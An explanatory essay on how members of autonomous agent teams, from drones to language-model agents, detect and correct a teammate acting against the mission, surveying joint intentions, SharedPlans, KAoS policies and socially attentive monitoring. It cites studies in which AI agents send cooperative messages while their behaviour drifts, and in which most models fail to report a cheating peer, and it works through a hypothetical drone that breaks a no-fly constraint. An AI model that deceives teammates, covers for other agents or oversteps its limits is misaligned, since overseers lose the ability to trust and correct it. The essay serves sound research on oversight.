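# How agents in a team detect and correct a member that acts against the shared mission

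## What peer enforcement is and where the idea comes from

In peer enforcement, members of a team detect, judge and correct the conduct of another member of equal standing. Human groups do this constantly. For example, a climber who sees a partner skip a knot says so without waiting for an instructor. Since the early 1990s, researchers who build teams of machines have argued that each machine needs to monitor the others because its own work depends on theirs. The machines may be drones, undersea vehicles or programs that run on large language models, the text-generating systems behind modern chatbots.

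Such teams often work where nobody can supervise them closely. The US Naval Postgraduate School's *Ethical Control of Autonomous Systems*, a project on undersea warfare, deals with vehicles that must follow their commander's intent throughout a deployment, even though harsh conditions, long distances and long missions limit the operator's control. Speed can also make close supervision difficult. In *Bad Apples in the Kitchen*, Heo, Kim and Suh (2026) studied language-model agents in a four-player, real-time version of the cooking game Overcooked. The agents chat while they play, so a teammate can keep sending cooperative messages while its behaviour drifts, and can do damage before the others work out what is wrong.

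Suppose four drones, A, B, C and D, are searching a flooded valley for survivors. Each has its own sector, and their operator's link to them is unreliable. The drones must stay out of the zone around an airport, keep at least 20% of their battery in reserve, and report every find. Halfway through the search, D leaves its sector and heads towards the airport zone. Nobody tested for this situation, and only A, B and C are close enough to intervene in time.

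### Conscience and righteousness

Rick Dove, a systems engineer who works on security, framed the problem in moral terms in a 2012 essay for INSIGHT, the magazine of the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). In *Righteousness and Conscience as a Path to Socially Acceptable Autonomous Behavior* (Dove, 2012), he asked what would govern self-driving cars in convoy, or weapons in swarms, when nobody supervises them and something unforeseen puts life, property or the mission at stake. He doubted that testing could settle the question, because the variety of environments is nearly infinite, complex systems fail in ways that nobody anticipates, and intelligent adversaries look for ways to interfere.

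Dove proposed borrowing from human society, which he argued works when each person has a conscience, the group has what he called a collective righteousness, and the two connect. Conscience is how a person tells right from wrong, and people feel remorse when they act against it. Collective righteousness does the same for the group. In the drone team, conscience would be whatever makes D check its own course against the airport rule, and collective righteousness would be whatever makes A, B and C respond when D has not.

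The account of righteousness comes from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, whose book *The Righteous Mind* appeared the same year. Dove relied on Allison George's summary of it. "Righteous" originally meant just, upright and virtuous, though in everyday use it often means judgmental and moralistic. Haidt argues that people evolved the ability to build shared moral frameworks and to punish, shame and ostracise those who do not behave rightly. Dove added that other animals also judge one another's behaviour.

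All this is an analogy, and only some of it applies to machines. Ostracism carries over quite easily, since three drones can stop accepting a fourth one's messages. Shame is harder to carry over because it depends on caring what others think. A drone doesn't care, so its designers would have to give it a substitute, such as a reputation score that affects which tasks it gets. Remorse has the same difficulty. Engineers can therefore take the division of labour between the individual and the group from the analogy, but they have to find the mechanisms themselves.

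### The machine as witness

Dove also drew on Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology who works on the ethics of military robots. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin gives six reasons why robots might eventually behave better in battle than soldiers do. Five concern the robot's own abilities, such as acting without fear or anger and not having to put its own survival first. The sixth is that a robot in a team with humans could be "independently and objectively monitoring ethical behavior in the battlefield by all parties", and could report the infractions it saw. Arkin suggests that its presence alone might make the humans behave better.

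Arkin had some evidence that people are reluctant to report their own teammates. In a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office, 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines surveyed in Iraq did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant. Only 43% of soldiers and 30% of Marines agreed that they would report a unit member for needlessly damaging private property. These figures don't show that a robot would do better, and Arkin claims only a "potential capability". The problems he lists as unsolved include translating the laws of war into a form that a machine can use and reliably recognizing who is a combatant. Without that recognition, a robot cannot reliably report the shooting of a civilian.

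Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012) give a further motive in *Moral Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*. They write that as people become involved later in the decisions of autonomous systems, someone has to make sure that the machines themselves keep to moral standards. This shifts the focus from robots that observe soldiers to robots that other robots might have to observe.

Whether an AI agent reports a cheating peer depends heavily on the model it runs on. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), AI agents worked in teams with a peer that cheated. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus mentioned the cheating in 90.0% of their final reports, and in 96.7% when they had been told to expect an auditor. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, the rate was 86.7% in both cases. The rate for every other model was between 0% and 20%. Expecting an auditor barely changed the overall rate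 (31.0% against 29.0%, not a statistically significant difference). A team designer therefore can't assume that an agent will act as Arkin's independent witness.

Arkin's robot also does less than Dove's analogy asks for. It watches and reports, whereas a righteous group passes judgement and imposes consequences.

### Techno-social contracts

Dove came to these questions from security, where he had long been interested in self-organising groups. In *Self Organizing vs Standards-Based System-Security Strategy*, Dove, White and colleagues described guerrillas, pirates and computer criminals as loosely coupled groups that share what they learn about tools, techniques and targets, and argued that conventional security was failing against them.

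*Techno‐Social Contracts for Security Orchestration in the Future of Systems Engineering* (Dove and Willett, 2020) returns to the social analogy in plainer engineering terms. It deals with security orchestration, the command and control behind security operations. Control means the messages and the infrastructure that carries them, and command means the rules for governing and adjudicating. Engineers had made progress on the messages, through OpenC2 and other efforts, but hardly anyone had explored how to automate command. Dove and Willett expected technology to have some autonomy, including the ability to form and maintain relationships with other technology. They proposed a techno-social contract, which sets out the terms of those relationships as explicit rules for protection within and between systems.

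For the four drones, control would be the message "D, state your heading" and the radio that carries it. Command would be harder to write. A contract might require any drone within 500 metres of the airport zone to answer such a query within ten seconds, allow a peer to alert the others if it doesn't, and allow two peers together to reassign the silent drone's sector. These rules don't require remorse or shame, but someone has to think of the right clauses beforehand, so they may not cover the unforeseen situations that worried Dove in 2012.

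For some time, the idea remained a research programme. Willett (2021), in *Security as a Functional Requirement*, lists techno-social contracts among eleven foundation concepts for an INCOSE security project that Dove led, and ties them to three aims: monitoring for anomalous behaviour, systems built for trust, and components that protect themselves. According to the project's charter, actionable research was at an early stage. Dove's more recent writing focuses more on defence against outsiders. INCOSE (2025) describes his essay "Attitudes", which opens an issue of INSIGHT, as a call for systems that stay secure through constant vigilance and resilience, in a world where organised crime and nation-states exploit connected systems. A teammate that goes wrong does not fit easily into that outlook because, unlike an intruder, it is authorised to be there.

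### The basic terms

The literature on agents has more exact words than "righteousness" for most of this.

| Term | Meaning | Among the drones |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | A program or robot that chooses its own actions in pursuit of a goal | Each drone |
| Team | Agents committed to one shared goal and to keeping each other informed about it | A, B, C and D, but not a news crew's drone over the same valley |
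| Mission | The shared goal together with the plan and roles for reaching it | Find survivors, one sector each |
| Constraint | A limit on how the mission may be pursued, which holds even when breaking it would help | The airport zone, the 20% battery reserve, the duty to report finds |
| Norm | A rule about expected conduct that an agent is able to break | "Stay in your sector unless you tell the others" |
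| Violation | Conduct that breaks a constraint or a norm, whether or not anyone intended it | D enters the airport zone, even if the wind carried it there |
| Sanction | A response to conduct that is meant to change it, from a remark to expulsion | B tells D to turn back |
| Regimentation | Making a violation impossible instead of responding to it afterwards | An autopilot that refuses any course into the zone |

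The commitment that separates a team from a crowd has a theory of its own, that of joint intentions.

By these definitions, D has broken a norm when it leaves its sector without telling its peers, but it has not yet broken a constraint. Its peers have to act on a forecast that it will, because if they wait until they are certain, D will already be in the airport zone.

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) sorts norms into obligations, prohibitions and permissions. The duty to report finds is an obligation, and the airport rule is a prohibition. Permissions matter to D's case because the same flight path may be proper if the plan allows a drone to leave its sector to help a neighbour.

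A rule that an agent cannot break is no longer a norm. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) distinguishes regimentation, which makes violations impossible, from enforcement, which responds to violations after they are detected. Regimentation suits the airport zone because a programmer can enter its boundary as coordinates. It suits the duty to report finds much less well, because an autopilot cannot force D to report a survivor whom D's software has not recognised.

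*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) states the definitions in symbols for language-model agents. At each time step $t$, agent $i$ receives an observation $o_i^t$ and uses its policy $\pi_i$ to pick an action $a_i^t$ based on its own observations and actions so far. Each agent's instructions include a set of norms $\mathcal{N}$, written in ordinary language. A function $V_{\mathcal{N}}$ takes the full transcript $\tau$ of one agent's conduct and returns 0 if the agent kept the norms and 1 if it broke them.

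That function is an oracle, which means its answers are correct by assumption. Real peers don't have one. Drone B decides from its own observations, which include a few glimpses of D and some radio messages, but the verdict depends on D's transcript, which B has never seen. Much of the difficulty of peer enforcement comes from having to judge a peer without that information.

The same work gives agents a simple form of "peer supervision". They can report each other, and a reported agent may be removed and earn nothing more. But these agents are competitors, and one agent's gain is another's loss, so removing a rival is attractive in itself. Teammates have an incentive to keep each other, because if A, B and C expel D, they lose a quarter of their searchers.

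### Self-control, supervision and fault tolerance

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to confuse with peer enforcement. The first is self-control, Dove's conscience, which is an agent's check on its own conduct. *Towards autonomous normative multi-agent systems for Human-AI software engineering teams* (2025) gives a programming example in which an agent's runtime monitor detects that the agent is breaking a privacy rule and immediately redacts the sensitive data. Similarly, if D compared its position with the map and turned round, it would be exercising self-control, and its peers would not need to act. Peer enforcement matters when D's own check fails or D has none.

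In supervision, someone with authority over the team makes the judgement. Berry, Wilkins and Lee (2003) describe a monitoring system of this kind that they built in *Execution Monitoring in Agent Teams*. It watches a team of humans and machines on behalf of an operator and estimates the value of each alert so as not to overload that person. The superior can also be a program. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* distinguishes a single enforcing authority from a "social approach" in which some of the agents, such as police agents, have enforcement powers. Police agents are a borderline case. If only drone A may ground the other drones, A is their superior, but if any drone may challenge any other, including A, the team has peer enforcement. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* notes a practical drawback of peer enforcement, which is that the agents'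 programmers have to build in the monitoring and enforcement themselves.

Fault tolerance keeps the work going when a part breaks. In slides on self-organising systems, Nichols and Dove describe a group of robots that search at random and decide independently, so that losing any one robot hardly matters. Their other examples include small groups of children who teach themselves with a shared internet connection, and they list peer pressure as part of what holds these groups together. If D's motor fails, fault tolerance is enough, because the others can spread out over its sector and carry on without having to determine whether D did anything wrong. But if D flies well in the wrong direction, it may pass every test of its motor, battery and sensors.

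The failure is then in a relation between teammates. In *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (2011), Kaminka and Tambe monitored such relations. For example, whether two drones are following the same plan, as they should be, depends on the state of both. Kaminka and Tambe warn that such failures can bring down the whole team.

### What D's departure asks of its peers

A, B and C have to notice that D is acting against the shared mission, judge what that means, respond, and be willing to do so at some loss to themselves.

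To notice that D is out of place, a peer must see D and know where D ought to be, so it needs some model of the plan and of D's part in it. It also needs spare attention, because a camera pointed at D can't be used to search for survivors at the same time. And it cannot rely on D's own messages, as the cooperative-sounding teammate in Heo and colleagues' kitchen shows.

Judgement is harder, because several explanations fit the same track. D's satellite positioning may have failed, so that D calculates that it is still in its own sector. A gust may have pushed it. It may have seen someone in the water just past the boundary and been about to report it. It may have received word that the airport has closed, or it may be carrying out an attacker's orders. A warning would help in some of these cases and do nothing in others, and if D had found a survivor, it would call D away from them.

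The peers then have to choose a response in proportion to what they know. They can ask D what it is doing, tell it to turn back, warn the operator, or divide its sector among themselves and stop relying on its reports. One of them could also physically block D's path, but it might have to enter the airport zone too. The milder responses take little effort and are easy to reverse, but they assume that D still responds to messages.

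Each of these steps has a downside for the drone that takes it. If B has 26% of its battery left, a chase could take it below the 20% reserve, and B would break a constraint itself while trying to enforce one. Each drone is better off if another goes instead, and if all three reason that way, nobody follows D. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) treats this as the key issue for any system whose agents monitor one another. The agents in its model earn a reward only when they discover a violation. Its mechanism gets every action monitored when violations are inadvertent, but the paper proves that when agents break norms strategically, no equilibrium (a stable pattern in which each agent does the best it can given what the others do) achieves perfect enforcement. This makes sense because if monitoring deterred every violation, the monitors would earn nothing and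 have no reason to keep looking.

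## What it takes to hold a sense of team and mission

Drone B can see that D is flying south. To judge that D is acting against the team, B has to represent who belongs to the team, what goal they share, which part of the work is D's, and which limits apply to them all. It also needs to know what obligations D has to the others, since a news crew's drone could cross the same sector boundary without breaking any obligation to the team.

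### Joint intentions

Drivers in ordinary traffic act at the same time and follow the same rules, but they are not a team. Cohen and Levesque (1991) argue in *Teamwork* that drivers who agree to travel as a convoy are different, because the group then behaves more like a single agent with its own goal.

*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows that a convoy needs more than two drivers who each intend to do their part as long as the other does, and who both know this. Suppose one driver leads another until the second knows the way home. If the leader realises that he doesn't know where the follower lives, nothing stops him from speeding off. The convoy can also break up over a misunderstanding. If the follower pulls over with engine trouble, the leader may conclude that the follower now knows the way, and drive on. Even if the leader would wait, the follower can't be sure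 of it and may be afraid to stop.

To repair this, Levesque and colleagues start from a single agent. An agent has a persistent goal $p$ if it believes that $p$ is not yet true, wants $p$ to become true, and keeps wanting this until it believes that $p$ is true, that $p$ can never be true, or that its reason $q$ for wanting $p$ no longer holds. This definition can't be extended to a team just by replacing belief with mutual belief, where each member believes something, believes that the others believe it, and so on. If one member learns privately that the goal is impossible, that member has to give it up, so the team no longer shares it. But the definition requires the team to share the goal until all its members mutually believe it is impossible.

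Their solution is a "weak goal". A member has a weak goal if it still wants $p$, or if it has privately concluded that $p$ is true or can never be true and wants the others to know. For two agents $x$ and $y$, the joint persistent goal is then:

$$\mathrm{JPG}(x,y,p,q)=\mathrm{MB}(\neg p)\wedge\mathrm{MG}(p)\wedge\mathrm{UNTIL}\big[\mathrm{MB}(p)\vee\mathrm{MB}(\Box\neg p)\vee\mathrm{MB}(\neg q),\ \mathrm{WMG}(p)\big]$$

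Here $\mathrm{MB}$ stands for mutual belief and $\Box\neg p$ means that $p$ will never be true. $\mathrm{MG}$ means that both mutually believe that each wants $p$, and $\mathrm{WMG}$ that each has at least the weak goal. Stretched to four drones searching a valley, the definition has three parts:

1. The drones mutually believe that the search is unfinished.
2. They mutually believe that each of them wants to finish it.
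3. Until they mutually believe that it is finished, impossible or pointless, each drone either keeps wanting to finish it or is trying to tell the others why it has stopped.

The third part creates the duty to report. If D flies off without telling the others, it breaks its commitment to them, even if it is right that nobody is left to find.

The weak goal in the 1990 definition has separate cases for success and impossibility but not for irrelevance, where a member privately learns that $q$ is false, for example because the operator has called off the search. That member still remains committed until the whole team believes that $q$ is false, so it can end its commitment only by telling the others. A team can also use $q$ to give its commitment an expiry date.

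A joint commitment also has to last through doubt, so C must carry on even if it suspects that D has stopped searching. Levesque and colleagues justify this by arguing that C can count on a teammate to tell it if the work becomes futile, and that the project would collapse if everyone quit at the first suspicion.

They define a joint intention as a team's joint commitment to carry out an action while its members mutually believe, throughout, that they are doing it. This is why people say "ready" before lifting a piano and "uh-huh" during a conversation. The drones would need to signal at the start and regularly send "still searching" messages. A joint intention also means no member will deliberately make a teammate's part impossible.

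The theory causes trouble for peer enforcement partly because it assumes that members can always reach mutual belief eventually, and sets aside cases where they can't communicate. With an unreliable radio, D can't tell whether the others heard its message, and B can't tell whether D received its acknowledgement. Engineers have to settle for something weaker than mutual belief, such as repeating a message until an acknowledgement arrives.

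The other is that a saboteur was never on the team. If D never had the goal of completing the search, by this definition there was no joint commitment for D to break, even if A, B and C thought there was. Levesque and colleagues compare this with international treaties, which depend on verification to settle suspicions as they arise, and they acknowledge that their account offers no way to detect deception. The drones need some standard that applies to D because it has a place on the team, whatever its private goals.

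### SharedPlans

A second theory centres on the plan. In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) describe Kate and Dan, who agree to cook dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. Neither has to know every detail of the other's recipe, but they can't both use the same pan at the same time.

In their model, which they call SharedPlans, a group has a collaborative plan when its members:

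- mutually believe in a way of doing the whole task (a "recipe"), which may still be incomplete;
- each intend that the group do the task, and that their partners succeed at their parts;
- have individual or joint plans for the parts.

The model depends on a distinction between intending *to* and intending *that*. In the worked example, Dan intends to make the lasagna, so he has to work out how and eventually do it. He also intends that Kate be able to make the appetizer, which rules out plans that would get in her way and gives him a reason to help, but doesn't commit him to making it himself. The plan also includes constraints, such as that they must cook indoors and that their recipe requires a clean kitchen.

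Grosz and Kraus are less strict about reporting than Levesque and colleagues. A member that can't do its part will tell the others if it still intends that the group succeed and believes that telling them will help. But a member may also abandon the collaboration, and whether it explains itself depends on its other intentions, such as wanting to work with the same partners again. Grosz and Kraus note that people differ in this and that designers can build either kind of agent.

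Applied to the drones, the two theories disagree about what counts as a breach:

| What happens | Joint intentions | SharedPlans |
|---|---|---|
| D privately concludes that the search is hopeless and leaves without a word | Breach, because D had to tell the others | Breach if D still intends that the search succeed and believes a message would help |
| D drops out because it prefers another task | Breach, unless the team made its commitment conditional on this | D may opt out, with or without an explanation |
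| C sees that B and D are about to need the same landing pad, and keeps quiet | C should care about both drones' parts, but the theory has no detailed rule for this | Breach, because C intends that both succeed and so must consider warning them |
| D cuts through the airport zone to save time | Breach only if the team wrote the limit into its goal or joint action | Breach if the limit is among the plan's constraints |

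For a team that can't call on a supervisor, the stricter duty to report seems the better choice. If drones may leave without explanation, B can't tell a drone that has opted out from one that has crashed. Some experimental evidence also supports the stricter duty. Grosz and Kraus describe a system Jennings built to manage electricity transportation, in which agents used an explicit model of joint intention. Jennings's results suggested that agents wasted less work when they told the group they couldn't do what they had committed to. However, SharedPlans gives more guidance on how teammates should help each other and where constraints belong. A designer could combine the two, as Tambe did in STEAM, the teamwork model that *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* uses to detect teammates who are following different plans.

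### From commitments to policies

Both theories describe what goes on in an agent's mind, and B can't look inside D's. To check each other, peers need rules about things they can observe or log.

*Implementing Collective Obligations in Human-Agent Teams using KAoS Policies*, by van Diggelen, Bradshaw and colleagues, describes one way to write such rules. KAoS is a software framework for governing agents from outside their code. Its policies authorise or forbid an action in a given situation, or impose or waive an obligation to perform it. For example, a designer can require every robot to beep before it moves. A program called a guard, on each robot's platform, checks the robot's movements against the policy. The designer doesn't need access to the robot's code.

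A duty such as "keep the crew safe" is hard to assign in advance because it isn't an action that any one agent can simply carry out, and the best agent for the job depends on what has gone wrong. Van Diggelen and colleagues therefore make it a collective obligation, which falls on the whole team, and add policies that turn it into duties for individuals. If the team has a leader, any member that notices a problem must notify the leader, who takes on the obligation and may make a plan and ask others to carry it out. Without a leader, a member that notices a problem must take the lead if it can deal with the problem, and otherwise must alert the whole team.

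One test of this used a simulated Mars mission with five astronauts and two rovers. An astronaut, Benny, is collecting rocks when his spacesuit fails, and his partner Brenda notices. In the version with a leader, Brenda notifies Herman, who asks a rover to bring Benny to the habitat, Albert to operate on him and Anne to nurse him, waiting for each to finish before asking the next. In the version with the most autonomy, Brenda alerts all six of the others. Anne takes the lead and sends the team all three tasks at once, with instructions about the order. The rover, Albert and Herman each volunteer for one.

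To check compliance, the system tests whether the required action was performed by its deadline. An agent can delegate the action or carry out a plan that "counts as" the action in that context. Here, taking Benny to the habitat and nursing him counts as ensuring safety.

If nobody helps Benny, the team has failed in its collective obligation, but the individual policies help narrow down who is responsible. Brenda is at fault if she saw the failure and told nobody. Anne is at fault if Brenda told her and she could have taken the lead but didn't. The obligations apply to every member regardless of what it wants, so they also cover a saboteur on the team.

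But the simulation doesn't show that a team can catch a member who breaks the rules, because its programmers wrote every agent to consult its guard and obey it. The published results are event logs from a simple animation, and Van Diggelen and colleagues left plan failure and replanning for future work.

### Mission failure and constraint violation

A mission can fail without anyone breaking a rule, and someone can break a rule in a mission that succeeds. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022), in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework*, build this difference into the mission plan itself. They represent a mission as a flow chart in which each box is a task that takes some time, such as searching an area. Three kinds of arrow can lead out of a box:

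- **Succeed** leads to the next task.
- **Fail** is only for a final failure that the vehicle can't recover from. If an engine doesn't start at the first attempt, the task simply continues.
- **Constraint** applies when the vehicle recognises that carrying on would conflict with an ethical constraint.

Brutzman and colleagues separate the last two because they often call for different next steps. A drone with a dead camera should probably go home, but a drone whose path leads into the airport zone can turn round and search somewhere else. A vehicle that follows a constraint arrow in time has therefore avoided a violation rather than committed one.

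*Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, an earlier position paper by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017), also used the constraint result for timeouts and for cases where a vehicle couldn't tell whether a task had succeeded. A peer that hears "constraint" over the radio would therefore still have to ask what happened. The paper's examples of constraints include no-fly zones, time limits, and actions that require prior permission, which are close to what the drones need.

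The Mission Execution Ontology is a formal vocabulary for describing these missions that lets software draw logical conclusions from the descriptions. It records which tasks each vehicle can execute and which impending violations each vehicle can identify. Before launch, software can check that the vehicles can do their tasks, that at least one route through the flow chart might achieve the goals, and that no route has a vehicle violating a constraint.

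These proofs are only as reliable as their assumptions. Brutzman and colleagues leave the conditions for success, failure and imminent violation to text and diagrams outside the model, and they assume that a robot understands its situation well enough to recognise when it is about to break a constraint. If D's positioning fails and D places the airport two kilometres too far south, it can fly into the zone even though the mission passed every check before launch. The language also doesn't assume that different names refer to different things, so the software may conclude that two entities in the model are the same one.

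The record of what each vehicle can identify is the most useful part for peer enforcement. A team would need to extend it to include which of its *teammates'* violations each drone can recognise. For example, B might see where D is but have no way to measure D's battery.

### The drone mission as rules

Combining these ideas, a designer could write the valley search like this. The time limits are illustrative.

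```
TEAM        A, B, C, D
GOAL        every sector searched, every survivor found and reported
REASON      the operator has not called off the search
PLAN        A: sector 1   B: sector 2   C: sector 3   D: sector 4

CONSTRAINTS (for every drone x, throughout the flight)
  C1  x stays outside the airport zone
  C2  battery(x) >= 20%
  C3  if x finds a survivor, x reports it within 30 seconds

NORMS
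  N1  before x leaves its sector, x tells the others where and why
  N2  if x believes that GOAL is reached or impossible, or that REASON
      has gone, x tells the others and repeats it until they acknowledge

COLLECTIVE OBLIGATION
  O1  if nobody has searched an unfinished sector for 2 minutes,
      the team gets a drone there within 5 more minutes
        - a drone that notices and can go: claims the sector, then goes
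        - a drone that notices and cannot go: tells the others

RESULT OF EACH TASK
  succeed     -> next task
  fail        -> tell the others, return to base
  constraint  -> stop before the limit, tell the others, take another task
```

When D flies out of sector 4 without a message, it breaks N1 but not yet C1. Two minutes later, O1 applies, and the others have to cover sector 4 whether or not D has done anything wrong.

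Some of these rules are much easier for peers to check than others. B can check C1 by watching where D flies. To check N1, B has to consider that D may have sent a message that the radio lost. To check C2, B probably has to rely on the battery level that D reports. C3 is the hardest, because B would need to know that D had seen a survivor and kept quiet. N2 depends on what D believes, so B can usually judge it only afterwards, if it learns that D knew the search was over and said nothing.

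### Two hard cases

Suppose D sees a man clinging to a tree inside the airport zone. It tells the others, flies in, confirms that he is alive and reports his position. D has served the goal and kept its teammates informed, so it has not breached its joint commitment unless the team wrote the airport rule into its goal or joint action. But D has broken C1, which applies even during a rescue because it protects aircraft that D may know nothing about. Under the flow chart, D can instead stop at the boundary, report what it can see and ask for permission.

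A designer who thinks a rescue should take priority can set that priority in advance. KAoS lets designers rank policies so that the higher one applies when two conflict, and a rule that allows entry to save a life could rank above C1. Brutzman and colleagues likewise assume that the mission plan already settles any competing ethical priorities. If nobody has settled them, D's peers should treat its flight as a violation, but not as disloyalty. D had the same goal as its peers, which matters for how they respond.

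Suppose C covers every metre of sector 3, stays clear of the airport, keeps its battery above 20% and reports everything it finds. It finds nobody, because it flies too high for its camera to pick out a person, and four people die in sector 3. The mission has failed even though C kept every constraint and, if flying over a sector "counts as" searching it, also did its job.

Whether C has let the team down depends on what it knew. If fog rolled in and C couldn't have known that its pictures were useless, it was unlucky. If it knew and carried on, it is at fault under both theories. Under SharedPlans, C intends that the group find the survivors, so it should have told the others or looked for a better way to search. Under joint intentions, C can't treat its sector as finished when it believes otherwise. The list of rules doesn't cover this, because the rules are about C's conduct and the fault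 is in what C knew. The designer can close this gap by defining "searched" more carefully, such as producing images sharp enough to show a person, but someone has to think of that before launch, and there will be other gaps.

### A mission in a prompt

A natural objection is that none of this applies to LLM agents, because joint intentions require beliefs, goals and commitments that persist over time. An LLM agent receives its mission as a few paragraphs of text at the start of its task, and it would pursue a different mission just as readily if the text were different. On this view, four such agents are following the same instructions, but that doesn't make them a team.

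Peer enforcement requires a standard that all the members share and that reliably guides what they do, but we don't have to settle whether the agents are really committed. The astronauts and rovers on simulated Mars were simple Java programs, and nobody would say they were loyal to Benny. Van Diggelen and colleagues argue that both simple and sophisticated agents can use their approach because it relies on obligations and authorisations instead of beliefs and intentions. A team of LLM agents can enforce C1 if its members can tell when a teammate's action breaks it, and usually change course when a teammate points out that their own action does.

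I think this reply works, but it leaves two things to check. The first is whether the agents share the same standard. Even if all four prompts contain the same paragraph, A doesn't know that D has received it or that D understands "sector 4" in the same way. Before they start, the agents could each restate the mission and acknowledge the others' versions. A team can also keep written house rules where every member can consult them.

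The other is reliability. The programmers of the Mars simulation guaranteed obedience, which no prompt can do. An LLM agent may follow the airport rule for an hour and then neglect it when a survivor appears just beyond the boundary. A designer can test for this by giving the agent a goal that it could reach faster by breaking a constraint, or a goal that becomes impossible halfway through. The designer then records whether the agent keeps to the constraint and tells its teammates.

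## Self-awareness and how an agent checks its own conduct

An agent that checks its peers also has to be able to find faults in itself, because a difference between two team members doesn't show which of them is wrong. Suppose the operator swaps C's and D's sectors, but B's radio misses the message. Ten minutes later, B sees D searching what B's outdated map shows as C's sector, and is about to raise the alarm even though D is in the right place.

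This requires self-awareness in a functional sense. An agent is self-aware to the extent that it has a model of its own role, state, commitments and reliability, and uses it to decide what to do. This definition doesn't depend on whether the agent is conscious. Dove's "conscience" would need such a model too, because an agent can't check its conduct without knowing what it is doing and what it has promised.

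| Part of the model | What B would record | A fault that B could then find |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Searcher, sector 2 | B is working from an old list of sectors |
| State | Position, battery level, current task | B has drifted over the boundary |
| Commitments | The constraints, and a promise to cover for A at noon | B has forgotten to tell A that it will be late |
| Reliability | Position accurate to 5 metres in the open and 200 metres near the cliffs | B can't tell which side of the airport boundary D is on |

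The reliability of B's information about itself matters most when B judges others. If B works out D's position from its own, an error in B's estimate of its own position also causes an error in its estimate of D's.

### Finding a fault by looking at teammates

An agent can do some of this checking alone, for example by comparing its position with its map. But if a sensor fails without warning, the checks that rely on it fail too. Kaminka and Tambe proposed using teammates as another source of information in *Social Comparison for Failure Detection and Recovery* (1997). Their method, SOCFAD, is based on a theory from social psychology that when people can't evaluate their opinions and abilities objectively, they compare themselves with others, and do so less the more those others differ from them.

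The agents flew helicopters in a battlefield simulation. In one exercise, a scout and two attackers had to fly in formation to a landmark, where the attackers would land while the scout went ahead to find the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed to detect the landmark. The other attacker landed, but the one that missed the landmark followed the scout into the battlefield. It had seen its teammate land but had no way to use that information.

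With SOCFAD, the failing attacker would go through these steps:

1. It infers from its teammates' movements which plans they are following. Each plan is a hierarchy, with "execute mission" at the top, a stage such as "fly the flight plan" or "wait at the point" below it, and a style of flying at the bottom.
2. It decides whose behaviour is relevant. Every teammate is relevant to the stages that the whole team shares. For individual tasks, it gives more weight to agents with the same role and rank, since a scout and an attacker should often be doing different things.
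3. It compares its own hierarchy with theirs from the top down and stops at the first difference. Here, it is flying the flight plan while they are waiting at the point.
4. It estimates how certain it is that something has failed. Under the theory of joint intentions, which these agents follow, all members must be in the same shared stage, so this difference is a sure sign of failure. A difference in individual tasks would only be a hint.
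5. It looks for a difference in beliefs that would explain the difference in plans.

Step 4 shows that the team has a problem but not which member is at fault. Kaminka and Tambe point out that earlier methods compared an agent with a model written by its designer and implicitly assumed that the model was right. Teammates can be wrong, so the agent also has to consider that the fault may be theirs.

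The successor system, SAM (Socially Attentive Monitoring), made the explanation in step 5 more precise. In *What is Wrong With Us?* (Kaminka and Tambe, 1998), the agent considers both what would make its teammates stop their old plan and what would make them start the new one. A team stops flying the flight plan when it meets the enemy or reaches the landmark, but only reaching the landmark is also a reason to start waiting at the point. The failing attacker therefore infers that its teammates believe they have reached the landmark. It adopts this belief, which triggers its own "wait at the point" plan, and it lands.

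Simple imitation would also have made this attacker land, but it would fail if the scout had missed the landmark instead. The scout would see both attackers land and would land beside them, and all three would wait there with none scouting ahead. By working out *why* the others have landed, the scout learns that it has reached the landmark and should go on ahead.

An agent could also just ask its teammates what they are doing. Kaminka and Tambe compare the two options by their cost and their risk of error. If $c$ is the cost of a method, $r$ the probability that it gives the right information, and $e$ the penalty for a mistake, an agent should watch instead of asking when:

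$$c_{\text{watch}}+(1-r_{\text{watch}})\,e \;<\; c_{\text{ask}}+(1-r_{\text{ask}})\,e$$

On the battlefield, a radio message could expose the helicopters to the enemy, so watching was usually better than sending one. The search drones have an unreliable radio, but no enemy is listening, so a short question may be worth sending.

Kaminka and Tambe tested SAM on a team of three agents by running every combination of agents missing the landmark. Only one agent used SAM, first as an attacker and then as the scout. At least one agent failed in 14 of these cases. SAM detected a failure in 11 and explained it in 9, and the team recovered in all 9. Methods that consider only an agent's own sensors would have detected none of the failures.

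SAM relies on visible differences between agents, and it failed to detect the problem in three cases where the agent running it could see none. In two of them, all three agents missed the landmark, so they behaved alike. In the third, both attackers missed it and the scout correctly flew on, but to the attacker running SAM this looked the same as flying in formation. The tests are variations on a single scenario, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often SAM would work elsewhere.

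### Weighing one's effect on the society

An agent that has found a fault still has to decide what it owes the others. Rose, Huhns and colleagues, in *An Agent Architecture for Long-Term Robustness* (2002), considered this with NASA missions in mind, where poor communication may force agents to make decisions locally. Their architecture has seven layers. The lowest reacts to immediate events. Those above it handle logical inference, then beliefs and intentions, then rational choice, then commitments to other agents, then the norms of the agent's society. In the top layer, the agent considers the long-term effects of its behaviour on that society, guided by principles that each give way to the ones before:

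1. Do not harm the mission, through action or inaction.
2. Do not harm the participants in the mission.
3. Do not harm yourself.
4. Make rational progress toward the mission's goals.
5. Follow established conventions.
6. Make rational progress toward your own goals.
7. Operate efficiently.

The ranking does not settle whether B should chase D. If B chases D, it leaves its own sector unsearched, which may harm the mission through action. If B stays, D may enter the airport zone, which may harm the mission through inaction. Both harms fall under the first principle, so B has to estimate which is worse.

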